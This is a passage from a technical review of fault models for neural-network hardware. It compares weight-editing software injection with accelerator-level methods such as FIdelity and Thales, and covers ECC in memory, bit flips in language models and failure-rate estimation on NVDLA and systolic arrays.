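The functional fault model in *FTT-NAS* (2020), a method for designing fault-tolerant networks, covers only part of this table. It sets a weight to 0 if its cell is stuck at high resistance, and to the positive or negative limit of the range if the cell is stuck at low resistance. That matches the faults in the first cell under the traditional encoding, but not the change of sign when the second cell is stuck at 1. Some designs spread the digits of one weight over several grids, so a stuck cell affects only some of them.

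Cells stuck at high conductance and cells stuck at low conductance can be equally harmful. In *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* (2024), the two faults had the same effect on accuracy when both cells of a pair were stuck at the same value, because the difference between the cells is zero either way. If only one cell fails, the kind of fault matters again, and *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance* cites a rate of cells stuck at high conductance up to 5.2 times that of cells stuck at low conductance. An experimenter needs to know the encoding, not just the number of stuck cells, to determine which wrong weights to inject.

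### What error-correcting codes remove

The low-voltage experiments deliberately caused errors in memory that had no error correction. Main memory at normal voltage has far fewer errors, and on data-centre GPUs it usually also has ECC. For this reason, Salami and colleagues left the on-chip memories out of their fault-injection study.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) lists the common faults of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in such GPUs. Some faults flip one bit or two adjacent bits in a 256-bit block. Others corrupt up to 16 or up to 32 neighbouring bits, and a few destroy the whole block. One defective circuit that drives part of a wordline can cause a 32-bit fault, which can corrupt two 16-bit weights at once.

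The conventional protection that Ko and colleagues used as a baseline corrected every fault of one bit, two adjacent bits or up to 16 aligned bits. It corrected almost none of the 32-bit faults, but it flagged 99.996% of them as uncorrectable, and only about 0.001% became silent errors. When two separate single-bit faults fell in the same block, it corrected them in about 5% of cases and flagged the rest. With this protection, the network almost never computes with a wrong weight, because the fault is nearly always either corrected or reported.

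Field studies of DRAM do not always agree on how common each kind of fault is. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) published a corrigendum to their field study of DDR4, a standard type of main memory, after finding a bug in their decoding of error addresses. The bug had made some single-bit faults look like two-bit faults, so single-bit faults were more common than first reported. The corrected results are closer to the usual model of a single bit flip, but single-bit faults are also the ones ECC removes most easily.

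Error counts can also mislead, because one bad device may report the same defect repeatedly. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of NVIDIA's A100 and H100, recorded more than 38,000 uncontained memory errors, over 90% of them from a few GPUs. When a GPU does contain an error, it stops the affected programs, and it can also replace a faulty memory row with a spare. A random-flip simulation that used the raw error count as its rate would spread the errors of a few bad devices over the whole fleet.

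Error correction helps much less at the error rates of low-voltage memory. If each bit fails independently with probability 1%, the chance of two or more errors in a 64-bit word is

1 − 0.99^64 − 64 × 0.01 × 0.99^63 ≈ 13.5%

SECDED, which corrects only one error per word, would therefore leave more than one word in eight uncorrected. Random weight flips remain a reasonable model for such memories and for buffers without ECC. On a well-protected GPU, they describe only the small share of memory faults that ECC neither corrects nor detects.

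### Weight faults in large language models

A stored error has more time to do harm in a language model, because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reuses its weights for each token. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. On a programming test, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. A bit flip in an activation while the models read the prompt lowered this to 40.2%, and a bit flip in a weight lowered it to 38.2%. Huang, Di and Li attribute the difference to duration, since the activation error directly affects one pass through the network, while the wrong weight stays in use until the answer is complete.

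A wrong weight does no harm if the model never uses it. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's blocks, called experts. A bit flip in a weight while the model processed the prompt lowered one such model's accuracy on a set of science questions by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for an ordinary model from the same family. Memory faults can also corrupt activations for longer than one pass, because language models store intermediate results for earlier text in a key-value cache. Flips in this cache lowered accuracy on the same questions by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

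Huang, Di and Li acknowledge that ECC may correct single flips in memory, so they also tested two flips in the same weight. Average accuracy for one model fell from 64.0% with one flip to 61.9% with two. This test is harsher, but SECDED would still detect the error because both flips lie in one protected word. The double flip better represents errors in memory with simple parity, which misses an even number of flips.

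Ko and colleagues compared language models with ResNet-50 by flipping random bits in weights and activations. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10^−9, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, lost accuracy at 10^−10. Ko and colleagues suggest that the structure of language models lets errors spread, but size probably explains part of the gap, as it did for VGG16 and LeNetCNN. One run of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B exposed about 157 billion numbers to possible errors, whereas ResNet-50 has only tens of millions of weights. The experiment also spread the flips evenly, although the paper describes faults that corrupt 16 or 32 neighbouring bits. The results therefore apply to unprotected memory with scattered errors, but not to the clustered faults that overwhelm ECC.

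Unprotected memory may become more relevant if designers remove some built-in error correction to save money. Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, propose removing ECC from the memory chips and leaving all correction to the memory controller. In their evaluation with language models, the system kept at least 94% of its error-free accuracy on two question-answering tests at a raw bit error rate of 10^−3, though throughput fell to 78%. The bit error rate is an assumption about what the memory delivers. *REACH* (2026), which studies a similar design, notes that public sources give no common way to calculate this rate from the errors in individual cells, since the circuits that read, remap and transfer the data also affect it.

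## How many outputs a fault in the logic corrupts

Editing a stored weight is a much poorer model of faults in a chip's arithmetic and control circuits, where many flip-flops hold a value for only a few cycles, than of faults in its memory. FIdelity, a method developed by He and colleagues, works out which outputs a bit flip in each kind of flip-flop corrupts and what the wrong values are. It requires a block diagram of the accelerator and the order in which the chip does its multiplications, but no RTL description. The injections run in TensorFlow.

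Earlier researchers used simpler models. He and colleagues criticise a 2017 study of error propagation, which Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) revisit in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. The 2017 study represented a transient fault in the datapath as one flipped bit in one software-visible value, and assumed that faults in control flip-flops had little effect. Others assumed that a fault in a control flip-flop always causes a visible failure. He and colleagues consider both assumptions about control highly inaccurate.

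### Four properties of accelerators

In a general-purpose processor, it is very hard to predict the effects of a flip without detailed RTL. Accelerators are more predictable because they do one job in a fixed order. FIdelity relies on four of their properties:

- A flip can change the network's answer only by first changing outputs of the layer that the chip is computing. The software can therefore put the wrong outputs into that layer and compute the later layers as usual.
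- Datapath flip-flops hold numbers that also exist in the software, namely inputs, weights, biases, partial sums and outputs. Each flipped bit has an exact counterpart there.
- The chip's schedule determines which outputs depend on a given datapath flip-flop in a given cycle.
- Control flip-flops are either local or global. A local one steers particular datapath flip-flops, for example by marking a multiplier's result as valid. A global one holds a setting for the whole layer, such as the number of filters, or a counter that produces memory addresses.

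### Reuse factor analysis

The reuse factor is easy to find at both ends of the datapath. A flip on the way into the on-chip buffer has the same effect as a flip in the buffer itself, and a partial sum always has a reuse factor of 1.

Between the buffer and the multipliers, the reuse factor has to be calculated from four facts. The flip-flop keeps the same value for H cycles. In cycle l of these, a set of compute units M(l) takes the value. Each unit m goes on using it for E(m, l) cycles, and in the y-th of those it works on the outputs N(m, l, y). The outputs at risk are

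F = ⋃ N(m, l, y), for l = 0 … H − 1, each m in M(l), and y = 0 … E(m, l) − 1

and the reuse factor is the number of different outputs in F. If the flip happens partway through the H cycles, only the outputs from that cycle onwards are wrong. Engineers do not have to repeat this for every flip-flop, because all those that hold the same type of value at the same pipeline stage have the same reuse factor. The factor also never increases from one stage to the next.

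He and colleagues applied the analysis to NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one grid of outputs, called an output channel. According to NVDLA's *Unit Description*, the accelerator has 16 groups of multipliers, each working on a different filter. All 16 groups receive the same inputs in each cycle, but each group keeps its own weights for at least 16 cycles in normal operation.

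If a bit of a weight flips just before the weight reaches the register that holds it for those 16 cycles, the register copies the wrong value, and 16 neighbouring outputs in one row of one channel are wrong. If the bit flips in the holding register itself, the number of wrong outputs ranges from 1 to 16 depending on the cycle, and averages 8.5 if all cycles are equally likely. A flip after the holding register corrupts one output, because a fresh copy of the weight arrives there in every cycle.

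All 16 groups use an input at the same time, so a flip in the input on its way to them corrupts 16 outputs, at the same position in 16 consecutive channels. The worst weight flip also corrupts 16 outputs, but they lie along a row instead of across channels.

He and colleagues also worked through the example of a systolic array modelled on Eyeriss, a research accelerator. In a grid of k × k multipliers, each weight passes from column to column, so one flip in a weight can corrupt k outputs in consecutive rows. A flip in an input that is used for k rows in each of t channels can corrupt k × t outputs. They did not check this example against RTL simulation.

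### The flip-flops of NVDLA

The next table gives the results for a convolutional layer on NVDLA. "Late" refers to the stages between the buffer and the multipliers and those inside the MAC units.

| Where the bit flips | Share of flip-flops | Outputs that can be wrong | How FIdelity sets their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, before the buffer | 2.5% | all that use the input | recomputed with one flipped input bit |
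| Weight, before the buffer | 4.8% | all that use the weight | recomputed with one flipped weight bit |
| Input, late | 16.2% | 16, in 16 different channels | recomputed with one flipped input bit |
| Weight, late | 21.6% | up to 16, in one row | recomputed with one flipped weight bit |
| Partial sum or output | 37.9% | 1 | one flipped bit in the sum or output |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 | a random value |
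| Global control | 11.3% | many or all | no values, counted as a system failure |

In a layer whose output channels measure 56 by 56, a tool that edits a stored weight can corrupt up to 3,136 outputs, the whole channel. A bit flip in a weight before it reaches the buffer has the same effect, but only 4.8% of NVDLA's flip-flops hold weights at that point. Another 21.6% hold weights later on, where a flip corrupts at most 16 outputs, about 0.5% of the channel. A flip in a partial sum corrupts one output.

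The difference is smaller for inputs. With a 3-by-3 filter that moves one step at a time, an input contributes to at most nine positions in each output channel. If the layer has 64 output channels, a flip before the buffer can corrupt up to 576 outputs, compared with 16 for a flip after it.

Flipping a bit in one finished activation, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with PyTorchFI, models this hardware better than editing a weight does. It changes one output of the layer, as does a flip in any of the 37.9% of flip-flops that hold partial sums and outputs. It does not represent the groups of up to 16 wrong outputs that faults in another 37.8% of the flip-flops can cause, or the effects of faults in global control.

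The number of corrupted outputs also depends on the type of layer. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for each input, so the chip uses each weight only once per image. If the chip processes one image at a time, a weight edit and a flip anywhere on the weight's path both corrupt a single output. In the matrix multiplications of a language model, a weight flip before the buffer corrupts a whole column of outputs, and a flip later on the path corrupts up to 16 values in that column.

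The number 16 is specific to this configuration. NVDLA lets a group of multipliers keep its weights for up to 32 cycles, a limit set by the size of the accumulator's buffer, so a flip could corrupt a longer run. In int8, the chip works on 32 filters at once, so one wrong input can presumably reach 32 channels.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Analysis of NVDLA Accelerators* (Nazzari, Passarello and colleagues, 2024) compared configurations of the chip. The failure rate could be up to 4.3 times lower for the same network accuracy, although inference then took 6.5 times as long. At the same speed, the rate could be up to 9.4 times lower, with a 1.1% loss of accuracy. The shares and reuse factors of one configuration therefore do not necessarily apply to every NVDLA chip.

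### From wrong outputs to a failure rate

To simulate a fault, FIdelity picks a category of flip-flop and a layer, randomly chooses one of the sets of outputs that a bit flip in such a flip-flop could corrupt, and changes the values of those outputs. For a flip in a weight or input, it recomputes only the chosen outputs, using the corrupted value. It then runs the remaining layers normally and checks the network's answer.

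Local control has no such counterpart in software. If a flip marks a valid result as invalid, the chip drops it and uses the next one from the same multiplier. If the flip marks an invalid result as valid, the chip accepts whatever intermediate value is there. A faulty selector switch may pass on any of its inputs, including one that no circuit is driving. He et al. therefore use a random value for the affected output.

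They assume that any flip in an active global flip-flop makes the system fail, rather than simulating global control. They base this on experiments in which the network's final answer was correct only about 15% of the time when about 10% of a layer's outputs were faulty.

Some flip-flops are idle when a particle strikes, and a flip then has no effect. He and colleagues distinguish three reasons:

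- The whole unit may be unused, like a decompression unit when the weights are not compressed.
- The unit may be in use but not the particular signal, as with floating-point circuits when the network uses integers.
- The unit may be waiting, for example for data from memory.

A performance tool published with NVDLA estimates the waiting times from the chip's configuration and schedule, so this step needs no RTL either. The failure rate of the accelerator's flip-flops is then

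FIT = FIT(one flip-flop) × N × Σ w(r) × s(c) × (1 − I(c, r)) × (1 − M(c, r))

where the sum runs over all layers r and categories c. N is the number of flip-flops, w(r) is the share of running time spent on the layer, and s(c) is the category's share of flip-flops. I(c, r) is the probability that the flip-flop is idle, and M(c, r) is the probability that the network masks the error. For global control, M is 0.

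He and colleagues used this formula and 46 million software injections to estimate failure rates for three image classifiers, an object detector and a translation network. Global control contributed most to the failure rate. The researchers had allotted 0.2 FIT to NVDLA's flip-flops, but the three classifiers exceeded that limit even when the researchers assumed that global flip-flops never fail.

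Whether the network fails depends on the size of the errors as well as the number of wrong outputs. When an injection corrupted exactly one output of an FP16 classifier, the classifier gave a wrong answer in under 4% of cases if that output changed by 100 or less, and in over 45% if it changed by more. One badly wrong output can therefore do more harm than 16 slightly wrong ones, so a fault model has to get the values right as well as the count. Error size may also explain why FP16 networks mostly had higher failure rates than integer ones, since a bit flip in an FP16 number can produce a much larger error.

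### Comparison with RTL simulation

He et al. tested the fault models on six layers from five networks, all in FP16. Three of the layers were convolutional, two were fully connected, and one was a matrix multiplication. They injected 10,000 faults into each layer in an RTL simulation of NVDLA, or 60,000 in total. Of these, 9,956 produced wrong outputs in the layer and 72 made the simulation time out. The other faults, about 83%, were masked before they changed the layer's output. They then simulated each of the 10,028 unmasked faults in software and compared the results by hand.

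In all 8,262 datapath cases, the software produced exactly the same wrong outputs, with the same values. This is very strong evidence for the datapath models on this chip. In the 138 local-control cases, FIdelity correctly identified the one wrong output but not its value. He and colleagues expect that random values would give similar results over a large enough sample, but they did not test this.

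Their finding about the size of errors gives some reason for doubt, because a flip that makes the chip drop one product out of several hundred may hardly change the sum, whereas a random FP16 value could be enormous. The effect on the total failure rate is probably small, because local control makes up 5.7% of the flip-flops and caused 1.4% of the unmasked faults.

The remaining 1,628 unmasked cases must have come from global control. He and colleagues continued simulating these faults through the rest of the network in software. About 9.5% of the global-control faults were masked, so the assumption that they always cause a failure is slightly pessimistic.

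That percentage probably leaves out faults that never disturbed the layer. If the 60,000 faults were spread evenly over the flip-flops, roughly 6,800 hit global control, and about three quarters of those had no effect on the layer's outputs. The formula's estimate of idle flip-flops has to account for these faults. He and colleagues say that flip-flops are rarely idle inside a busy unit, but their case-by-case comparison covers only unmasked faults. It is therefore much better evidence for how an unmasked fault appears in the outputs than for how often faults are masked.

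The comparison also shows that faults in global control often give no warning. All 72 time-outs came from global control, but they made up only about 4% of its unmasked cases, and the rest produced wrong numbers. *Thales*, however, treats such faults as crashes that leave the network with no answer. FIdelity counts both time-outs and wrong numbers as failures in its FIT rate, but an engineer who relies on crashes to reveal faults in control logic would miss most of the cases seen in the RTL simulation.

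### The 25-fold underestimate

He and colleagues also calculated failure rates with what they call a naive technique, which flips single bits in values that software can see. For the same layers, its estimates of NVDLA's failure rate were up to 25 times lower than FIdelity's. They did not calculate the failure rate by RTL simulation, which is over 10,000 times slower than FIdelity and would have taken more than 100 million CPU hours. The factor of 25 therefore compares two software methods, and nobody has measured it on the hardware, although FIdelity's error patterns are well tested.

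Global control probably explains most of the gap, whose direction is surprising at first because editing a stored weight corrupts more outputs than most real flips do. Suppose a network tolerates 99% of random bit flips, about what Mahmoud and colleagues found for their classifiers. If 11.3% of flip-flops always cause a failure and the rest do so in 1% of cases, the overall share of failures is about 12%, twelve times the naive figure of 1%. For a network that tolerates 99.5% of flips, the factor is about 23. This calculation leaves out idle flip-flops, so it shows only that global control could produce a gap of this size.

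*Thales* gives more direct evidence from three larger networks on NVDLA, using a measure that also weights each value by its chance of being hit. Estimated accuracy under faults was more than 10% lower with global control included than without it. The estimate without global control was slightly higher than that of ordinary software injection, because a flip in a flip-flop corrupts fewer outputs than an edited weight does. Ordinary software injection therefore slightly underestimates accuracy under datapath faults and greatly overestimates it for the chip as a whole.

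This helps to reconcile FIdelity with the systolic-array results of Tonetto and colleagues, in which software injection made networks look more vulnerable than RTL injection did. They injected RTL faults only into the array of multipliers, which contains local control signals but none of the global settings. Whether software injection overestimates or underestimates the danger thus depends on which flip-flops the comparison includes. A chip whose global control is already protected would be closer to the case Tonetto and colleagues tested than to the one behind the factor of 25.

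### Other accelerators

He and colleagues validated FIdelity on one design. Its principles should apply to similar chips, but the numbers in the NVDLA table often do not. *Thales* describes a systolic array of 32 by 32 multipliers in which 30.56% of the flip-flops hold inputs, 30.56% weights, 21.87% outputs and 17.0% control signals. This simple design has no flip-flops before the on-chip memory, so it has none like the 4.8% in NVDLA that can corrupt a whole output channel.

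A fault in local control can also corrupt more outputs than it does in NVDLA. Tonetto and colleagues studied two local control signals in Gemmini, an open-source systolic array. One indicates to a processing element that new data have arrived. If a flip clears it, the element skips one multiplication, and only its own output is wrong. The other signal makes each element take the sum from the element above it, which should happen only when the array loads or unloads data. If a flip switches it on during the calculation, the element receives the wrong sum and passes the signal down. In an 8×8 array, a flip in the top row can corrupt all eight outputs of a column, while one in the bottom row corrupts a single output.

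FIdelity allows for local signals that control several datapath flip-flops by combining the outputs that depend on each flip-flop, so the reuse factor of 1 for local control is a result for NVDLA rather than a general rule. In Gemmini, the wrong values are sums with one product missing or sums that belong to a neighbouring output. FIdelity substitutes random values instead, which Tonetto and colleagues count among its limitations.

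Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, tested a commercial chip for small devices. They injected more than two million faults into the chip's RTL for each of three networks, compared with the 60,000 used to validate FIdelity. They tested versions of the chip with 32, 64, 128 and 256 multipliers. A larger array of multipliers divides the work differently, which changes how often the chip reuses each weight and input, and therefore which outputs a fault corrupts. The share of wrong answers caused by each part of the chip also changed with the size of the array, even for parts that do no multiplication.

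On the smallest version, the most vulnerable part was the traversal unit, which controls the flow of data to and from the multipliers. The unit that applies the non-linear functions to finished outputs takes up almost the same area but was far less vulnerable. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to masking in the non-linear functions and the network's general tolerance of errors. The reuse factor may also contribute, since a flip at that stage should affect only one output. The data-transfer unit has twice the area of the weight decoder but was only about as vulnerable, because the chip seldom uses the data-transfer unit.

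These results agree with FIdelity's emphasis on control, reuse and idle time. They do not test its predictions directly, because Tyagi and colleagues counted wrong final answers rather than wrong outputs within a layer, and they also left out crashes.

A processor that executes instructions is further from FIdelity's assumptions. Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Faults Are Equal*, injected 100,000 faults into the RTL of Spatz, an open-source vector processor, while it multiplied matrices. Among storage-element faults with a visible effect, at least 91% corrupted data passing between the processor's units. The rest disturbed the signals that coordinate those units, which can halt the system.

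In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues flipped single bits in the numbers entering the arithmetic units. One flip could corrupt one or several elements of the result, depending on where and when it happened. The average count of corrupted elements also depended on the number format. It was lowest for an 8-bit floating-point format, and for FP16 it fell when the processor added up the products in FP32. The reuse factor counts the outputs that use a wrong value, regardless of number format, but how many of those outputs change also depends on the arithmetic.

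### Faults outside the model

FIdelity covers flips of one or more bits in a single register during a single cycle, but not one event that upsets several registers. It can also model errors in an on-chip memory.

Particles can also strike the logic gates between the flip-flops and set off voltage pulses there. He and colleagues consider this a minor problem for particle strikes, but Tyagi and colleagues argue that it has grown with smaller transistors, lower voltages and faster clocks. They represent it by a higher fault rate for each flip-flop:

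FIT(with logic faults) = FIT(flip-flop) + α

Assuming that a flip-flop captures every pulse gives an upper limit for α. At this limit, every part of the Ethos-U55 comes out as less reliable. The assumption changes the calculated rate of flips but not the pattern of wrong outputs.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments on Spatz, at least 75% of the pulses with a visible effect were in the circuits that execute vector instructions. At least 75% of the effective flips in storage elements were in the processor's local data memory, which would normally be a candidate for ECC.

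Reuse factor analysis also depends on a regular schedule. *Thales* points out that networks which process graphs or three-dimensional point clouds use some values in a layer more often than others, because the connections between their data points are irregular. A single reuse factor per category would then be wrong for many values. FIdelity covered only inference when it was published in 2020, but He (2023) extended it to training in *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*.

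## How likely each weight or activation is to be hit

FIdelity identifies the outputs that a flipped bit corrupts, but a network's accuracy under faults also depends on how often faults reach each value. *Thales* uses the layer sizes, the number of operations and the chip's mix of flip-flops to calculate the probability that a fault reaches each weight or activation.

### A grid of flip-flops and clock cycles

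Tyagi, Gan and colleagues represent one run of a network as a grid in which each row is a flip-flop and each column is a clock cycle. A transient fault hits one cell at random. A value occupies every cell whose flip-flop holds it during that cycle. If all flip-flops have the same raw fault rate and the grid has a million cells, the fault has a 16 in a million chance of hitting a weight that stays in one flip-flop for 16 cycles.

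*Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) used a similar grid of memory bits and clock cycles for ordinary programs. A flipped memory bit does nothing until the program reads it, so one injection can represent all the cycles between a write and the next read, but its result must then count once for each of those cycles. For one test program, 53.83% of faults appeared harmless when every injection counted equally, compared with 87.07% under the correct weighting.

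The plain average that tools such as PyTorchFI produce is

average accuracy = (1/N) × Σ A(j)

where the sum runs over the N places in the software where a bit can flip, and A(j) is the accuracy on the test set with a fault at place j. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues weight each accuracy by the probability p(j) that a fault hits that place, and call the result resiliency accuracy (RA):

RA = Σ p(j) × A(j)

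A(j) comes from FIdelity's fault models. Suppose a network has only two values, and accuracy falls to 90% if a fault hits one and to 50% if it hits the other. The plain average is 70%, but if the more sensitive value occupies only a tenth of the grid, RA is 86%.

The sum includes some places that ordinary tools leave out. The software treats one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs as the same numbers, but the chip holds them in different flip-flops at different times, so *Thales* counts them separately. It also gives each control flip-flop its own variable, which has no counterpart in the network.

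The paper describes RA as the AVF of a neural network, although a high RA means that faults seldom do harm and a high AVF means that they often do.

### The probability for a single value

If all flip-flops have the same raw fault rate, the probability that a fault hits a particular weight or activation is

p(j) = (operations in the layer / operations in the network) × (flip-flops of that type / all flip-flops) × (1 / number of values of that type in the layer)

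The layer's share of operations is a proxy for its share of running time, and so for the fraction of the grid's columns that belong to it. The share of flip-flops that hold values of this type gives the fraction of rows. Each value gets an equal share of the cells where these columns and rows meet. Dividing p(j) by the number of bits in the value gives the probability for one bit.

Take two layers that each perform half of a network's operations, one with 1,000 weights and the other with 100,000. On the systolic array in *Thales*, 30.56% of the flip-flops hold weights. For each weight in the smaller layer, the probability is

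0.5 × 0.3056 / 1,000 ≈ 1.5 in 10,000

and for each weight in the larger layer it is about 1.5 in a million. Both layers as a whole receive the same number of hits. A tool that picks weights uniformly would put 99% of its faults in the larger layer.

In real networks, the probability of a fault also varies widely between layers. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to have a fault as one in the twelfth. In two small digit classifiers on NVDLA, fault probabilities in the last layer were about a hundredth of those in earlier layers, because the last layer took less time to run.

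In an unprotected memory that stores all the weights throughout the run, the larger layer would receive 99% of the hits. But *Thales* covers only flip-flops and assumes that ECC or parity protects the memories.

### Checks against RTL simulation

The formula assumes that the chip computes one layer at a time, keeps each value in only one type of flip-flop, holds all values of the same type in a layer for the same length of time, and never leaves a flip-flop idle. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues tested it in RTL simulations of a 32×32 systolic array. They tested one small synthetic layer exhaustively, with 2.6 billion injections, and injected 332,000 randomly chosen faults into layers from four real networks. In one layer with 200,736 weights, the time a weight spent in a flip-flop had a standard deviation of only 0.025 cycles, so the assumption of equal times held almost exactly.

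They then compared the calculated probabilities with the simulated ones for inputs, weights, outputs and control, and found a correlation of 0.9998. This test is not very demanding, because the simulator injected faults evenly across the flip-flops. About 30.56% of the faults were therefore bound to hit weight flip-flops, and the formula starts from the same percentage. The measurement of how long each weight stayed in a flip-flop is better evidence that individual weights are equally exposed.

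The main errors came from fully connected layers, which used only 74.0% of the hardware on average. Their calculated probabilities differed from the simulated ones by 6.4%, and by at most 4.0% when the calculation used the actual utilisation.

A flip in an idle flip-flop has no effect in this model, so the network keeps its fault-free accuracy A₀. If U(j) is the fraction of time for which the hardware is in use, the corrected formula is

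RA = Σ p(j) × [U(j) × A(j) + (1 − U(j)) × A₀]

The researchers tested this on two complete image classifiers, with 20 random images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Hardware in use | RA from RTL simulation | RA from *Thales*, corrected for idle hardware | RA from *Thales*, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CifarNet | 26.3% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
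| ResNet-18 | 36.7% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 82.8% |

The correction reduced the error from 4.34% to 0.70% for CifarNet and from 6.35% to 1.58% for ResNet-18. These percentages are relative to the accuracy that remains under faults, and the errors are larger relative to the accuracy lost. Faults lowered CifarNet's accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points, which assumes that it classified all 20 images correctly without faults. The corrected estimate was off by 0.65 points, at least 9% of that loss, and the uncorrected estimate was off by 4 points, more than half of it.

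The utilisation figures came from RTL simulation, the slow step that *Thales* otherwise avoids. An engineer without the RTL would need another source, such as the performance tool that He and colleagues used for NVDLA. Utilisation can also differ between parts of a chip. In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) kept their whole array busy during fault injection. They acknowledged that with a typical network, the circuits behind the array might wait for it, which would skew the results.

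The correction may also underestimate the harm done by faults in control flip-flops. A setting for the whole layer can matter even while the multipliers wait for data, and a flip that marks an empty result as valid can do harm because the hardware is idle.

### Importance sampling

Calculating p(j) is quick, but finding A(j) requires running the whole test set once for each fault. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, has about 3.5 billion places where a fault can occur. Testing them all at one second each would take 111 years.

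Tyagi, Gan and colleagues therefore draw K samples, choosing place j with a probability q(j), and estimate RA as

RA ≈ (1/K) × Σ p(j) × A(j) / q(j)

where the sum now runs over the samples. Dividing by q(j) compensates for places that the sampler picks more or less often than real faults would hit them. In the long run, any choice of q(j) that leaves out no relevant place gives the right answer, but a poor choice takes far more samples.

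Uniform sampling is a poor choice here. If faults in the two-layer example could hit only weights, each sample from the smaller layer would contribute 50.5 times its accuracy to the average, and each sample from the larger layer about half its accuracy. A thousand samples should include about ten from the smaller layer. If chance produced 15 and every accuracy were 100%, the estimate would be about 125%. In the experiments, uniform sampling also gave estimates above 100% for all three larger networks, and the estimates had not settled after several thousand samples.

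The ideal q(j) would be proportional to p(j) × A(j), but finding it requires the sum that the method is trying to estimate. *Thales* offers two approximations. The simpler one treats A(j) as constant, so the sampler picks each place as often as a fault would hit it, and the estimate is the average accuracy of the samples. The other also accounts for bit position, assuming that a flip in the highest exponent bit lowers accuracy by 15%, a flip in any of the next four exponent bits lowers it by 8%, and a flip in any other bit has no effect. These rough figures from a profiling run affect only how quickly the estimate converges, and this version converged fastest.

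Both were faster than sampling values in proportion to the number of multiply-accumulate operations that use them. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) similarly assumed that the chance of a fault originating in an output channel equals that channel's share of the network's operations. They left refinements for particular hardware to future work. Operation counts partly account for reuse, but not for how many flip-flops of each type the chip has.

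The comparison of sampling methods was exhaustive only for the two digit classifiers. For AlexNet, MobileNet and YOLOv3, the researchers took 500,000 random fault sites and treated them as the complete set. The experiment shows how quickly each method reaches the formula's result, but doesn't test whether the formula is right for a given chip.

Importance sampling can also find harmful faults. In *ISimDL*, Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023) choose weights, activations and bits by their gradients, which measure how strongly each affects the output. The proportion of critical faults was up to 15 times as high in their samples as in random ones. Such faults are useful for training a network to withstand errors, but to calculate a failure rate from them, an experimenter would have to correct for the biased sampling and add the hardware probabilities, which the gradients do not contain. Bires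 and colleagues correct for uneven sampling, but they weight each group by how common its values are in a fault-free run, regardless of how long the chip holds them.

### Comparison with PyTorchFI

The plain average from PyTorchFI makes networks look almost immune to transient faults. AlexNet's accuracy fell by only 0.7% on average and YOLOv3's detection score by 1.2 points. With the probabilities and error patterns from *Thales*, the drops were 11.4% for AlexNet, 12.0% for MobileNet and 8.2% for YOLOv3. (The paper's related-work section says at one point that uniform software sampling underestimates RA, but its measurements show the opposite.)

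Most of the difference comes from global control, because *Thales* counts a crash as zero accuracy. Global control contains 11.3% of NVDLA's flip-flops, so this assumption alone accounts for nearly the whole drop for AlexNet and MobileNet.

The assumption is probably too pessimistic. In the RTL injections by He and colleagues, about three quarters of the faults in NVDLA's global control seem to have left the layer's outputs intact. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues themselves report that 4.79% to 7.13% of transient faults caused crashes in the four networks they used for validation, where control flip-flops make up 17.0% of the array. If the crash figures come from the same array, fewer than half of the control faults caused a crash.

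The comparison also left out the formula's correction for idle hardware. If only 26% to 37% of the hardware were in use, as with CifarNet and ResNet-18, a 12% drop would shrink to between 3% and 4.4%. The plain average would still understate the danger, but by much less than the published comparison suggests. This estimate is rough because NVDLA's utilisation may differ and its control hardware may stay active when the multipliers are idle.

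A further test used FIdelity's error patterns but gave every fault site the same probability. The resulting accuracies were below RA, which the researchers attribute to an exaggerated influence of control faults. Realistic error patterns can therefore still give an unrealistic average when all fault sites are treated as equally likely.

The researchers also used RA to guide an automatic search for network designs. The best four networks from this search had an RA 9.0% higher on average than the best four from a search guided by the plain average. But the researchers judged both groups by RA, so the result depends on the same assumptions about control.

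### Workloads that break the assumptions

A layer's share of operations is a good measure of its share of running time only if the chip finishes each layer before starting the next and performs operations at a steady rate. If a layer spends much of its time waiting for memory, an engineer could replace the operation count with measured running times. If a scheduler runs several layers or networks at once, the flip-flops can hold data from more than one of them in the same cycle, and the simple product no longer works.

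Fault probabilities are also hard to estimate for sparse accelerators, chips that speed up calculations on matrices with many zeros. *Special Session* (2021), a review of reliability in machine-learning hardware, lists Eyeriss v2 and NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs among them. When a chip skips multiplications by zero, two weights in the same layer may spend different amounts of time in flip-flops, and for activations the difference can change from one image to the next. A single probability for the whole layer may still be right on average, but it is wrong for individual weights.

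Mixture-of-experts language models also expose their weights to faults unequally. Huang, Di and Li found that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on two question-answering tests. Weights in the inactive experts occupy no flip-flops in the arithmetic units, so dividing flip-flop faults equally among all the weights would assign them faults that cannot reach them. A single error in the router, the small part that selects the experts, can change the selection and badly damage the answer. Huang, Di and Li consider such faults rare because the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters. That reasoning works for memory faults, but every token passes through the router, so its share of flip-flop faults should be somewhat larger than its share of the parameters.

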